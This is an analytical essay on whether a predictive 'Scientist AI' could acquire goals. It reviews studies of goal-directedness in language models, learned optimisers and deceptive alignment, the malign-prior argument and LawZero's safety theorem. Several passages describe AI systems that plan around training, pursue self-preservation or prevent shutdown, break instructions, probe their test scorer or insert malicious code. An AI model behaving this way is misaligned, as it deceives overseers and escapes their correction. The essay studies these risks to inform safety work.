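A model that chooses at random scores 0 and one that uses its abilities fully scores 1, even if those abilities are poor.

The tests use simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model has to measure the blocks and stack the two tallest. With five blocks, on average, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to reach 17 cm but reaches only 16.2 cm. Its score is (16.2 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.6. To estimate the height each model could reach, Everitt and colleagues first had it measure a single block as its only task, then ran 10,000 simulations of what a builder with the same measuring errors would achieve.

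There were four main tasks:

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Build those towers as well, despite random errors and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia |
| Combined | Do all of this, starting with the measurements |

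Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each 30 times per task with three, four and five blocks. Most did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall slightly short when they had to gather information.

The models fell short mostly in measuring. Each reading was typically off by 10 per cent, or 0.9 cm for a 9 cm block, while neighbouring blocks in a set of five differ by only about 0.8 cm on average. Averaging nine readings would reduce the error to 0.3 cm. All the models took fewer readings when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. The length of the larger tasks doesn't fully explain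 this, because the Gemini models generally did better when they went through the same steps one at a time in an equally long conversation.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it fell far short of what its abilities allowed. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same in all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the ranking was also similar in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. These results suggest that a prompt can set a model's goal, but how hard it tries depends more on the model.

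The scores did not closely follow ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given pair of towers when that was all they had to do, but in the larger task they did no better than the other models. This is some evidence that intelligence and goal-directedness can vary separately. But it comes from only eight models, which also differed in training and are now several generations old. The researchers left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's responses.

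Everitt and colleagues measure only how fully a model pursues the goal in its prompt, so a low score doesn't mean that the model has few goals. They point out that developers may also have trained it to keep its answers short or to finish quickly. A model that takes one reading and moves on might be pursuing one of those aims efficiently, which would lower its score.

Arghal and colleagues also wanted to avoid confusing effort with ability. GPT-OSS-20B chose fewer optimal moves as their grids grew larger and the walls denser, which might mean only that the task was too hard. So they rotated or reflected the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, which changes the layout but not the difficulty. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect. The model's behaviour seems to have depended on where the goal was and how to get there, not on accidental features of the grid. This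 is fairly good evidence that a prompt can give a model a goal it pursues in many settings, though it comes from one model and one kind of task.

### Subgoals that nobody wrote down

A prompt usually gives a system more goals than the one it states. MacDermott and colleagues explain why by proving that if a system can influence next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. If the office system can lower the bill only by reducing the meter reading, it will appear to be aiming for a lower reading, even to an observer who doesn't know that its final goal is a lower bill.

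Arghal and colleagues tested how GPT-OSS-20B handles intermediate goals by putting a locked door in front of the goal square and a key elsewhere in the grid. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs, but the prompt had explained the key and the door, so the model didn't have to discover the subgoal on its own. When they removed the door, the key had no use, yet the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key.

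In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal and one of them had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. If it would otherwise have taken each route half the time, its score for the goal of getting the key is about 0.06 nats by the formula above, so the attraction was weak. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent in the same grid without a key. On the simulator view, the model may tend to collect the key because it imitates people in mazes, and a key in a maze nearly always matters in stories and games. Nobody has tested this explanation here.

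Imitation could bring in more serious goals in the same way. Bengio and colleagues warn that a system which has only learned to imitate people might reproduce their instinct for self-preservation. An energy manager in a log has reasons to avoid dismissal, and a model that continues the log may write as someone who wants to keep the job. Self-preservation could also arise without imitation, because it helps with almost every other goal. The office system can't cut the bill if it is switched off, so the task alone could give a capable enough planner a reason to prevent shutdown.

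In the incidents of July 2026, agents adopted subgoals that were far removed from their tasks and that their instructions didn't mention, such as learning how a scorer worked or slipping malicious code into a real software project. But these models had far more training than an untuned predictor, so the incidents don't show what a prompt would do to a Scientist AI.

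## Whether training a system to predict well gives it goals

Even if a developer never used the Scientist AI as part of a loop and nobody gave it a goal in a prompt, it might acquire one during training. Training searches through an enormous number of possible networks for one that makes few prediction errors. If networks that plan and pursue goals make the fewest errors, a thorough enough search might find one. Intelligence would then come with a goal, and that link would hurt Bengio's proposal more than any other.

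### Optimisers that training finds

Evan Hubinger and four co-authors gave the best-known version of this worry in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training is an optimiser because it adjusts a network's weights to improve a score. The resulting network may also be an optimiser, meaning it searches through options for the one that does best by some standard. That standard may not match the score used in training. They compare this to evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who care about many other things and often use contraception.

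Hubinger and his co-authors expected training that favours simple networks to encourage learned optimisers, because a short search procedure can produce a lot of good behaviour. A chess program that looks ahead needs far less code than a list of the best move in every position. Limiting computing time has the opposite effect, because looking ahead is slow.

A predictor can search without having a goal in Bengio's sense. A program that forecasts the weather may search for the state of the atmosphere that best fits this morning's measurements without preferring sunshine to rain. A system that predicts a grandmaster's next move needs to find strong moves, but it doesn't have to prefer that White wins. The dangerous case is a network that searches through its own possible answers and ranks them by what will happen after it gives them. Such a network might still predict accurately throughout training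 so that training doesn't change its weights, which Hubinger and his co-authors call deceptive alignment. Its developers then couldn't infer anything about its goal from its low error.

One critic of the Scientist AI thinks selection for accuracy could produce an agent in this way despite the designers' efforts to prevent it. Another argues that the system doesn't need a hidden goal. A powerful predictor will probably form hypotheses about itself, and any mismatch between its model and the world could then have the same effect as a lasting goal. For example, a forecaster with a slight bias towards alarming figures might cause bank failures that made its forecasts come true. This bias could do serious damage, but it wouldn't change if customers stopped reacting, so it wouldn't overcome resistance as a goal might.

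### Agents inside a short theory

The Scientist AI averages over many theories, so a goal might also enter through one of them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described how this could happen in a 2016 post, *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?*. A later essay, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, expands on his argument with examples.

The Solomonoff prior is an idealised rule for prediction that considers every possible computer program. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs get more weight, and programs that contradict the data drop out. A short program could set out the laws of some universe and run it. If intelligent beings evolve there, they add nothing to the program's length, just as a short program can print a million digits of π. If the program treats some place in that universe as its output, the inhabitants might work out that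 somebody elsewhere uses such programs to make predictions. They could write correct data in that place for a long time, then write something false when a false prediction would serve their goals.

An honest program, which describes our own universe, also needs bits to pick out one stream of data, such as the readings of a particular instrument. The inhabitants of the other universe can work out which stream matters, so the hostile program might even be shorter. Suppose, with invented figures, that the laws of each universe take 500 bits, picking out the instrument takes 200, and specifying the other universe's output takes 150. The hostile program is then 650 bits long and the honest one 700, so the hostile program gets 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as much weight.

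Bengio and colleagues (2025) reply that adding an agent with goals to a theory takes extra bits. Ten extra bits would cut the theory's prior probability by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and they expect elaborate agency to need many more. The addition would also tend to make the theory's predictions worse, because any of the network's limited computing resources used to plan a takeover would be unavailable for explaining the data. They call the lower prior and worse predictions a double penalty, but add that the threat needs more research.

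The figure of 1,024 is right if someone adds an agent to a finished theory. But the agents in Christiano's program follow from its laws, so they add nothing to its complexity. Any good theory of human text must also describe people who plan and deceive. It would therefore already contain the machinery for planning, and a hidden agent would need only a goal and a connection to the answers.

The penalty also applies to each addition separately. Ten bits can form 1,024 different strings. If every string described a different hidden goal, the theories with hidden goals would together weigh as much as the theory without one. Most strings wouldn't describe a goal at all, so the combined weight depends on the share of possible additions that do. We can't work out that share from the bits argument.

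The point about computing resources is more convincing. A program that runs a universe until intelligent life evolves may be short, but no real network would have enough computing power to run it. Christiano's original argument is therefore a problem for an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, not for a system that LawZero could train. However, a learned optimiser could be compact and fairly quick without simulating evolution. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 paper's claim that a Scientist AI becomes safer as it gets more computing power. If limited computing power makes hidden planning less likely, adding more should weaken that protection.

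### Notes passed through the data

The Scientist AI keeps no memory between queries, which should make it hard for a hidden agent to follow a plan over time. One critic objects that the system could still pass information to itself through the outside world. Its answers influence what people write, and some of that text may enter the data for the next round of training.

LawZero's most detailed reply is in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026). Each training run uses a fixed dataset. Developers may later record the effects of the system's answers and add them to a larger dataset for another run. But the run that produced the system ends before anyone reads those answers, so their effects can't improve the system's score in that run. Training therefore gives no advantage to networks that leave notes.

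This removes the reward for leaving notes, but a predictor's outputs can still affect later training data, and a pattern can spread that way without a reward. Suppose a predictor has a quirk that leads people to write a certain kind of text, and training on such text tends to produce the same quirk. The quirk will then survive from one version to the next although nobody selected it. The bank forecaster that settled on 0.99 after retraining showed a similar effect.

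Developers might also select such patterns unintentionally. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues forbid choosing among checkpoints (saved versions of a network) by how they perform after release. But a company that keeps the products its customers like and drops the others makes the same kind of choice more slowly. The paper's safety theorem covers a single training run, so it doesn't address selection over several generations of a product.

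### Training without regard to consequences

Consequence invariance is meant to ensure that training does not select for agency. Informally, it requires that neither the training objective nor the choice of checkpoint reward or penalise a predictor for the effects of releasing its answers. The predictor may still learn to predict those effects.

In the November talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) explains that banning actual two-way contact with the world during training would not be enough. If training also counted the errors that the system predicted it would make after release, training could favour biased answers that influenced engineers to provide more computing power, since that would reduce later errors. His design therefore also excludes anticipated interaction.

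The 2026 paper also gives a formal version based on relabelled futures. A relabelling swaps some of the ways the world might turn out, while the past stays the same and every event keeps its prior probability. For example, it could exchange heads and tails for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. A training process is consequence-invariant if no such swap affects it. Two predictors that differ only by a swap must get the same score, and training must treat them alike. A process that gave extra credit whenever a published forecast led to heads would fail this test.

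In the paper's main example, a marker starts at zero on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the system announces the probability that the marker will go right, and any probability it announces between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the true one. A system could steer the marker to +5 by announcing 3/4 whenever it is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above. The marker would drift right by half a step per move and reach +5 in ten moves on average. Every forecast would be accurate, so a test of accuracy could not detect the steering.

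Consequence invariance rules out the steering system. Left and right are interchangeable here, so an invariant system's announcements at opposite positions must add up to 1. The steering system announces 3/4 at both +3 and −3, which adds up to 1.5. But a system that pulls the marker back to zero announces 1/4 at +3 and 3/4 at −3, which adds up to 1, so consequence invariance allows it. In this example, the property rules out steering only when the target has an equally probable mirror image.

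Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the system's queries can express, which they don't analyse. The real world has few obvious ones. Nobody has described a symmetry that swaps futures in which people can switch off an AI system with futures in which they can't, while leaving every event as probable as before. The formal property may therefore offer little protection where outcomes matter most, so most of the protection would have to come from the informal ban on rewarding consequences. The researchers leave the exact relation between the two versions for later research.

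They suggest one practical way to satisfy the informal version. Developers would train the system's beliefs about the past on the data and derive its forecasts from those beliefs, but prevent forecast errors from changing the beliefs. Training would then keep a belief only because it explained the data, not because it led to convenient predictions.

### How rare dangerous predictors would be

Training might produce an agent by accident, even if nothing in the process favors one. The 2026 paper argues that training is very unlikely to accidentally produce an agent that causes harms no single wrong answer could cause, such as an AI system escaping human oversight. A predictor serving as a guardrail would have to approve many dangerous steps to cause such a harm, and its errors would have to fit together.

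Bengio illustrates the idea with the board game Go. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a player has to make 100 moves, random play wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰. He proposes the negative base-2 logarithm of this probability, about 664 bits, as a score for how much agency winning requires. He infers that agentic predictors are an exponentially small part of the space of all predictors.

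Computers play Go well because developers train them to win. Training also finds accurate predictors, even though they are extremely rare among random networks. Rarity makes a kind of network unlikely only if training doesn't select for it. The 2026 paper therefore considers what share of equally accurate predictors is dangerous, which is a more useful question.

Its safety theorem measures accuracy by a loss, *J*, which is zero when a predictor gives exactly the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from its prior and its data by Bayes' rule. The authors treat the posterior as the honest answer. They divide the possible losses into narrow bands, so that all predictors in a band are about equally far from it.

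The designers also specify a harmful event, *H*. A predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers, with the guardrail in place, raises the log-odds of *H* by more than a chosen limit compared with a system that never answers. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). With a limit of 0.1, for instance, a risk of 1 per cent could rise to about 1.1 per cent. The theorem states that at every step of training

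P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* (*R*_shell in the paper) is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. *C* (*C*_bad) is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase that share within a band. If at most one in a billion predictors in each band is dangerous and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

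The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous share before training is at most *R*, and training multiplies it by at most *C*, so the share after training is at most *C* × *R*. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it has the same limit. The hard part is showing that *C* and *R* are small, and the authors say that neither can be computed directly in practice. If training raised the dangerous share a billionfold in the example above, the bound would be 1 and would rule out nothing.

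The algebra needs only the first of the following assumptions, but the full safety argument needs them all:

- Training raises the dangerous share within a band by no more than a fixed factor, and never reaches predictors that had no chance of appearing at the start.
- The dangerous share is tiny in every band before training.
- Training doesn't reward or penalise predictors for the consequences of their answers.
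- The prior and the data are neutral, so nobody has chosen them to make honest answers lead to harm.
- A predictor that gave the honest answer to every question would be safe behind the guardrail, even over many answers.

The paper illustrates the scale involved in the second assumption with a hypothetical guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require the guardrail to approve 100 bad replies to each, or 10,000 errors in all. If 1 per cent of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper stresses that the figures are only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

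A network's answers are probably not independent of each other, because the same weights produce them all. A network that wrongly treats flattery as harmless will approve it for every user. If one in a million equally accurate networks has this flaw, and the flaw is enough to cause the harm, then *R* is at least one in a million.

A simplified calculation shows how much it matters whether a network's errors are independent. Suppose the errors fall at random over a million independent questions, 10,000 of which matter to a harmful plan. On average, 1 per cent of the total squared error falls on those questions, and the chance that at least 10 per cent does is below 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰⁰. But if the million answers depend on only 100 independent features, one of which matters to the plan, the chance rises to about 1 in 800. In an appendix, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues accept that dangerous predictors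 might not be so rare if the relevant errors lie in directions where networks can vary widely with little effect on the loss.

A learned optimiser could coordinate a network's errors. The paper replies that the origin of the errors doesn't matter, since a harmful plan needs the same rare pattern of errors whether an optimiser or ordinary inaccuracy produces it. This would be true if networks gave each answer independently. But if planning is an efficient way to predict well, networks that plan may be common among accurate ones, and a few of them might have goals that produce exactly this pattern. Taking *R* to be small at low losses therefore rules out much of Hubinger's worry by assumption.

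A reader of the 2025 paper raised a related doubt by imagining developers who keep choosing a network's weights at random until they find an accurate one. He didn't think people would consider this safer than ordinary training. In the theorem, this method corresponds to *C* = 1, because random choice doesn't favour dangerous networks over equally accurate safe ones. The bound would then be *R*, so the method would be only as safe as the average accurate network.

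In the paper's favour, an internal planner that always answered honestly would do no harm, and one that lied would have to lie about safety questions. The authors require training to give these questions substantial weight. But a plan that needed 10,000 lies among ten billion safety questions would affect one answer in a million and barely change the average loss.

### Objections from within the paper

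Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also respond to the objection that a model's answers may not reflect what it has worked out internally, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. In their design, a component called the Explainer proposes statements in ordinary language that are relevant to a question. The predictor gives each statement a probability, and these probabilities feed into the final answer. A misleading explanation should therefore create inconsistencies, which training penalises. But a network might encode beliefs that it can't express in words, and the authors concede that they haven't fully solved the problem.

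In his talk, Bengio claims only that with enough data and computing power, the system might withhold something it knows but would not confidently assert a falsehood. Even this claim depends on words keeping their ordinary meaning inside the system. He has arguments that they should, but says he can't completely rule out that their meaning drifts.

The same issue affects whether the system picks up human goals. Most of its data would record claims people have made, so it might learn what people say rather than what is true. The paper proposes making the system consider "X is true" as a possible cause whenever its data include "someone wrote X". The system then has to judge claims in every field it reads about. The authors assume this method will work, but treat that assumption as something to test by experiment. They also plan to train the predictor from scratch, because existing language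 models have already learned to imitate people.

Another objection is that nobody can calculate a Bayesian posterior exactly for a problem of this size. The authors answer that an approximation introduces errors but no reward for steering the world, and that a more cautious guardrail can allow for those errors. But some questions have no determinate answer even in principle. The probability of *B* given *A* is P(*A* and *B*)/P(*A*), which becomes 0/0 if *A* is impossible. Any reply would then satisfy the training objective, and Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a hidden agent could exploit this freedom. They propose rejecting questions with an impossible or extremely improbable premise.

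The reply to Christiano's worry is less satisfactory. The theorem uses the Bayesian posterior to judge which predictors are dangerous, so it gives no protection if hostile theories dominate the posterior. The 2026 paper answers that a posterior can describe a malicious agent without being one. Users could discover the agent by asking for explanations, and the system would predict the agent's harms and make the guardrail stricter. This is a good answer if the theory describes the harms truthfully, but the inhabitants of Christiano's simulated universe would make their theory predict safety just when danger was near. Only a prior that gave such theories little weight would help, and the paper gives only an informal argument for that neutrality.

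LawZero's public summary, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the argument as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". The argument covers only goals that arise inside the predictor. It excludes deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and agents that use the predictor as a component. The full paper also excludes maliciously designed queries and interactions between several predictors. The exclusion of agents matters in practice, because a short program can make a predictor part of an agent, and LawZero says it is now working on agentic extensions.

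### Training on outcomes

One defender of the Scientist AI makes a case that doesn't depend on the theorem. He places training methods on a spectrum and expects them to produce more dangerous agents when they reward outcomes in the world, measure those outcomes over long periods and give the system rapid feedback. It also matters how much of the world lies between the system's outputs and the outcome. His examples run from training on a company's share price to scoring answers directly:

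| Training method | What earns a good score | Time over which training measures success |
|---|---|---|
| Acting to raise a company's share price | The later price | Years, with many actions per second |
| Reinforcement learning for current language models | Success at a task | Much shorter |
| Scoring each answer directly | The answer itself | Little or none |

The first method directly selects for behaviour that changes the world. The last method might still produce an agent by accident. Developers could also create one deliberately by training a system to copy an existing agent's outputs, so the training data matters as well as the scoring rule.

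One critic of the paper accepts that there is a spectrum and that LawZero's proposals push away from agency. But he thinks agents will emerge more readily than the defender expects, and that all the proposed safeguards may fail once a system has superhuman abilities. Another reader points out that less agentic training may need more computing power to reach the same ability. The two sides disagree mainly about how quickly the risk falls as training moves away from outcomes.

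Researchers could measure how training affects a model's goals by giving it the same tasks after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after reinforcement learning. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024), by Margaret Li and co-authors, compared language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, though it didn't measure goals. The later versions were worse at predicting the next word in ordinary documents. When given the same prompt several times, they reused the same phrases, which the authors interpret as a sign of an implicit plan for the text. This suggests that rewarding outcomes moves a model away from pure prediction, but planning a paragraph is very different from seeking power.

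More recent evidence about dangerous subgoals comes from finished models. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether ten models working as command-line agents would break instructions in order to do something useful for many goals, such as preserving themselves. They varied whether anyone was monitoring the agent, how clear its instructions were, and whether it could finish the task honestly. They then used programs to inspect the computer's state and determine what the agent had done.

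Such behaviour was rare in the 1,680 runs, but it occurred in most of the models. Two of the ten models, both Gemini, accounted for 66.3 per cent of the cases, and three tasks accounted for 84.9 per cent. If high intelligence alone produced such behaviour, it would probably be spread more evenly among capable models. The uneven results suggest that training and circumstances matter a great deal, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues compared models that differ in many ways, so their totals can't show which stage of training is responsible.

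OpenAI found that one training run reinforced its agents' attempts to probe their test environment, which is more direct evidence that training can strengthen such behaviour. But these agents already had tasks, so the finding doesn't show what training for accuracy alone would do.

The Scientist AI can't yet provide that evidence. Bengio presented it as a proposed design in *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, an invited talk at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. The July 2026 safety paper reports no experiments. It lists requirements for converting raw text into attributed claims, but doesn't give a finished algorithm.

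The paper proposes a way to test its central assumption. Researchers would train networks from many random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. If they found many, they would refute the claim that such networks are rare. Finding none would be weaker evidence, because the search might have missed them.

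## Whether high intelligence can be reached without acting

The objections so far hold that an intelligent system will acquire goals or new ways to act. Some critics also argue that a system without goals or affordances can't become very intelligent. If so, the Scientist AI might be harmless but too weak to compete with systems that act. Legg and Hutter's definition makes action part of intelligence, which would make this objection true by definition, so it is only interesting if intelligence means acquiring knowledge and reasoning from it.

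One critic's argument is about causal knowledge. Scientists want to know which things occur together, and also what would happen if somebody changed something. The critic argues that a system can't learn the effects of a change, however much data it has, unless it acts or starts with assumptions about causes.

### Two coins

Suppose that X and Y are coins. Each lands heads half the time, but they agree in 80 per cent of tosses:

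| | Y tails | Y heads |
|---|---|---|
| X tails | 40% | 10% |
| X heads | 10% | 40% |

A hidden mechanism might make Y match X 80 per cent of the time, or it might make X match Y. Either mechanism would produce exactly this table. Watching a million more tosses would make the percentages more precise but would not show which mechanism produced them.

Now suppose somebody forces X to show heads. If X causes Y, then Y lands heads with probability 0.8. If Y causes X, forcing X has no effect on Y, which still lands heads with probability 0.5. Suppose Y lands heads in 16 of 20 such trials. This result is (0.8/0.5)¹⁶ × (0.2/0.5)⁴, or about 47, times as likely if X causes Y as if Y causes X. The 20 interventions therefore give evidence about the direction of causation that even a million observations could not provide.

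A third thing, such as a magnet under the table, might also control both coins. Forcing X would then leave Y at 0.5, just as it would if Y caused X, so the experimenter would have to force Y as well to tell the two cases apart.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) confirms the critic's basic point that knowing how often two variables occur together is generally not enough to identify which causes the other. Identifying the cause also requires experimental data or further assumptions, but neither has to come from the system's own actions.

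### Learning causes from other people

The simplest assumption is that causes come before their effects. If X always happens before Y, then Y doesn't cause X. Something else could still cause both, as when a barometer falls before a storm.

A system can also learn about causes from what people write. Another reader of the proposal thinks this is good evidence because people are usually right about causes. The critic replies that such a system would only index existing knowledge and wouldn't be a scientist. But combining existing knowledge can produce new ideas. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that fish oil made blood less viscous according to some papers, while others linked viscous blood to Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts circulation in the fingers and toes. He suggested from reading alone that fish oil might help. Someone still had to run a trial to test this,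 and a small one later supported it for some patients.

Records of experiments are even more useful. Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI's data to include measurements from medical studies and replicated experiments. The critic objects that the system would learn only conditional probabilities, which describe associations, but they can also describe interventions. Given that an experimenter forced X to heads, the probability of heads on Y is 0.8 if X causes Y and 0.5 if Y causes X. Anyone who reads enough records of such trials can work out the mechanism without running one, as long as the experimenter's choices didn't depend on something that also affected Y.

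Richens and Everitt point out that a system can sometimes learn which variable causes the other from incomplete data, if the data come from a changed environment. Suppose the system sees only X, but knows that somebody has tampered with Y so that it lands heads 70 per cent of the time. If Y causes X, X will land heads in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 per cent of tosses. If X causes Y, X will still land heads in 50 per cent of tosses.

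The critic is therefore right that causal knowledge requires assumptions or interventions, but it doesn't follow that the system itself must intervene. Gaining causal knowledge without intervening is hardest on questions that nobody has investigated.

### Experiments that people carry out

For such questions, Bengio and colleagues propose that the Scientist AI suggest experiments and humans perform them. The system would start with several theories and look for the experiment it expects to reduce its uncertainty about them the most. If it considers both coin mechanisms equally likely, its uncertainty is 1 bit. Watching another toss would not reduce that uncertainty, while forcing X to heads would reduce it by about 0.07 bits on average.

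Since nobody can list every possible experiment, they would train a generator, entirely inside the computer, to propose informative ones more often. The generator would suggest an experiment, and the Scientist AI would pick a theory in proportion to its probability and predict the result as if that theory were true. Repeating this many times shows which experiments best distinguish between the theories.

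This arrangement mostly moves the affordance to people. The laboratory still intervenes in the world, and the system's suggestions influence how it does so. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe an assistant in smart glasses that guides the wearer through a physical task. They count it as an agent that acts on its surroundings through a human. A Scientist AI directing a laboratory would have the same kind of affordances.

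However, the assistant adapts its guidance to what the wearer has just done, whereas the Scientist AI's predictor would learn from an experiment only in the next training run. Another difference is that the scientists can refuse a suggestion, though how much that protects them depends on the pace of the work. A chemist can think over one proposal a week, but a technician who has to review hundreds a day will probably approve most of them without much thought.

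Experiments chosen for the information they provide can still do harm. For example, the most informative way to study bank panics might be to announce falsely that a bank is about to fail. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have a guardrail screen the proposed experiments. They would also rule out experiments in which the system tampers with the source of its data, since a generator might otherwise propose tampering as an easy way to appear to learn a lot.

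Relying on people also takes time. If a problem requires 50 experiments in succession and people need a week for each, the work will take almost a year. A system that controlled a robotic laboratory and needed only a day for each would finish in about seven weeks.

### What the theorems about agents prove

Two mathematical results from Google DeepMind may seem to show that intelligence and agency go together. Richens and Everitt ask what a decision-maker has to know to cope with changes in its environment. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment. The doctor has to assess their risks without experimenting on them, which requires knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

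"Robust agents learn causal world models" proves that if a system makes the best decision after every change to its environment in a broad class, its decisions reveal the causal structure of everything that affects its success, except in some finely balanced cases. If its decisions are only close to the best, they reveal that structure approximately.

The proof relies on finding the point at which a decision changes. In the coin example, suppose the system must bet on Y without seeing either coin. It knows that somebody forced Y to tails with probability *q* and otherwise forced X to heads. If X causes Y, the probability of heads on Y is 0.8 × (1 − *q*), so the system should bet on heads until *q* reaches 0.375. If Y causes X, the probability is 0.5 × (1 − *q*), so it should bet on tails as soon as *q* is above zero. Anyone who varies *q* and watches the bets can therefore identify the mechanism.

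The bet has no effect on the coins. Richens and Everitt prove their theorems only for tasks like this, where decisions don't change the environment, though they expect the results to extend to tasks where decisions do. The tasks covered include ordinary prediction and classification, so their "agents" include systems that only predict. The theorems show that a predictor needs causal knowledge to cope with a changing world, but not that it must act to get this knowledge.

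Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that do change their environment. The agent can see the whole environment, which has a finite number of states, and receives goals made up of several steps. A world model here is a set of probabilities for what each action will lead to in each state. Suppose the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on every goal of up to *n* steps. They prove that anyone can then use its choices to estimate each probability *P* with an error of at most

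√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If an agent does at least 90 per cent as well as possible and the true probability is 0.5, the error is at most about 0.11 when *n* is 51 and 0.03 when *n* is 501. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have learned a more accurate model, though one that pursues only immediate results need not have learned any. The method worked in a small simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims a similar result for agents that see only part of their environment.

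Both results show that ability requires knowledge, but not that knowledge is enough for ability. For example, an experienced taxi driver must know the streets, but a map with the same information can't drive. Acting doesn't guarantee causal knowledge either. Richens, Abel and colleagues describe an agent that pursues every goal in its environment as well as possible, yet no one could tell from its behaviour whether X causes Y or Y causes X when the two change together. The agent would need to know which causes which only if the environment itself changed.

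The theorems do suggest one way that training agents could produce intelligence, because an agent that has to reach many different goals must learn how its environment works. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any objective that depends on the variables the model describes. A Scientist AI with such a model would therefore already contain most of what a capable agent needs, and a planning program could supply the rest. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a project to train language models to simulate agents' environments, tests both keeping the world model separate from the agent and combining the two. Its developers evidently treat whether to combine them as a design choice.

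### Why agents may learn more

Even if a system can learn without acting, acting might help it learn faster. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen makes the best-known case for this in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI, in this sense, gives people information and lets them decide how to act.

Part of his argument is economic. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, speeding up everything else can at most double the system's speed. People can also make the results worse. He writes that in chess tournaments where humans could consult programs, players who overruled their program were increasingly losing by about 2007.

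Gwern argues that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose not to act. He grants that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. The argument is also about the best possible systems, so it doesn't show how much better an agent would be for a given amount of money or computing power.

His examples are more informative. A network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to work on a problem, and which examples to learn from. Suppose an alloy melts at an unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees. Finding the melting point to within a degree would take on the order of a thousand tests at random temperatures, but only ten if each test is at the middle of the remaining range, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024.

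But an AI needs very few affordances to choose a temperature, since a person can heat the alloy. Many of Gwern's other examples happen entirely inside the computer. Bengio and colleagues would even allow reinforcement learning to tune a network's settings if nothing outside the computer affected the reward. As one forum commenter points out, picking training examples is far from full autonomy.

Gwern's objection to fixed data is harder to answer. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their work contain few examples of what follows them. A system trained on these records may do badly in unusual situations. This is a particular problem for a guardrail, which has to recognise dangerous actions that people have rarely or never tried.

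The Go program AlphaGo is his clearest case of learning by acting. It first learned to predict human moves, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Chai and Railton add that its successor, AlphaZero, learned without human games and played better as a result. They conclude that agency is a core part of how AI systems become more intelligent, because every action tests the system's expectations.

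However, the Go programs needed hardly any affordances, because the rules of Go are completely known and a computer can generate millions of games without affecting anything outside itself. The programs did have the goal of winning, so they are better evidence that intelligence benefits from training towards a goal than that it requires power over the world. No comparable simulator exists for a human body or an economy, so a system would have to learn about these from real experiments.

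AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, and Chai and Railton note that people don't usually consider it an agent. Bengio and colleagues cite it as evidence that scientific progress doesn't always require agentic AI. But it works in a single field, and Richens and Everitt cite research which found that its predictions had not improved understanding of how proteins fold. It also depended on a great deal of human action, because it learned from structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over decades. AlphaFold shows that a system can make very accurate predictions in one field without acting, but leaves open whether a system could do science across many fields without acting.

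### Whether prediction needs more computing power

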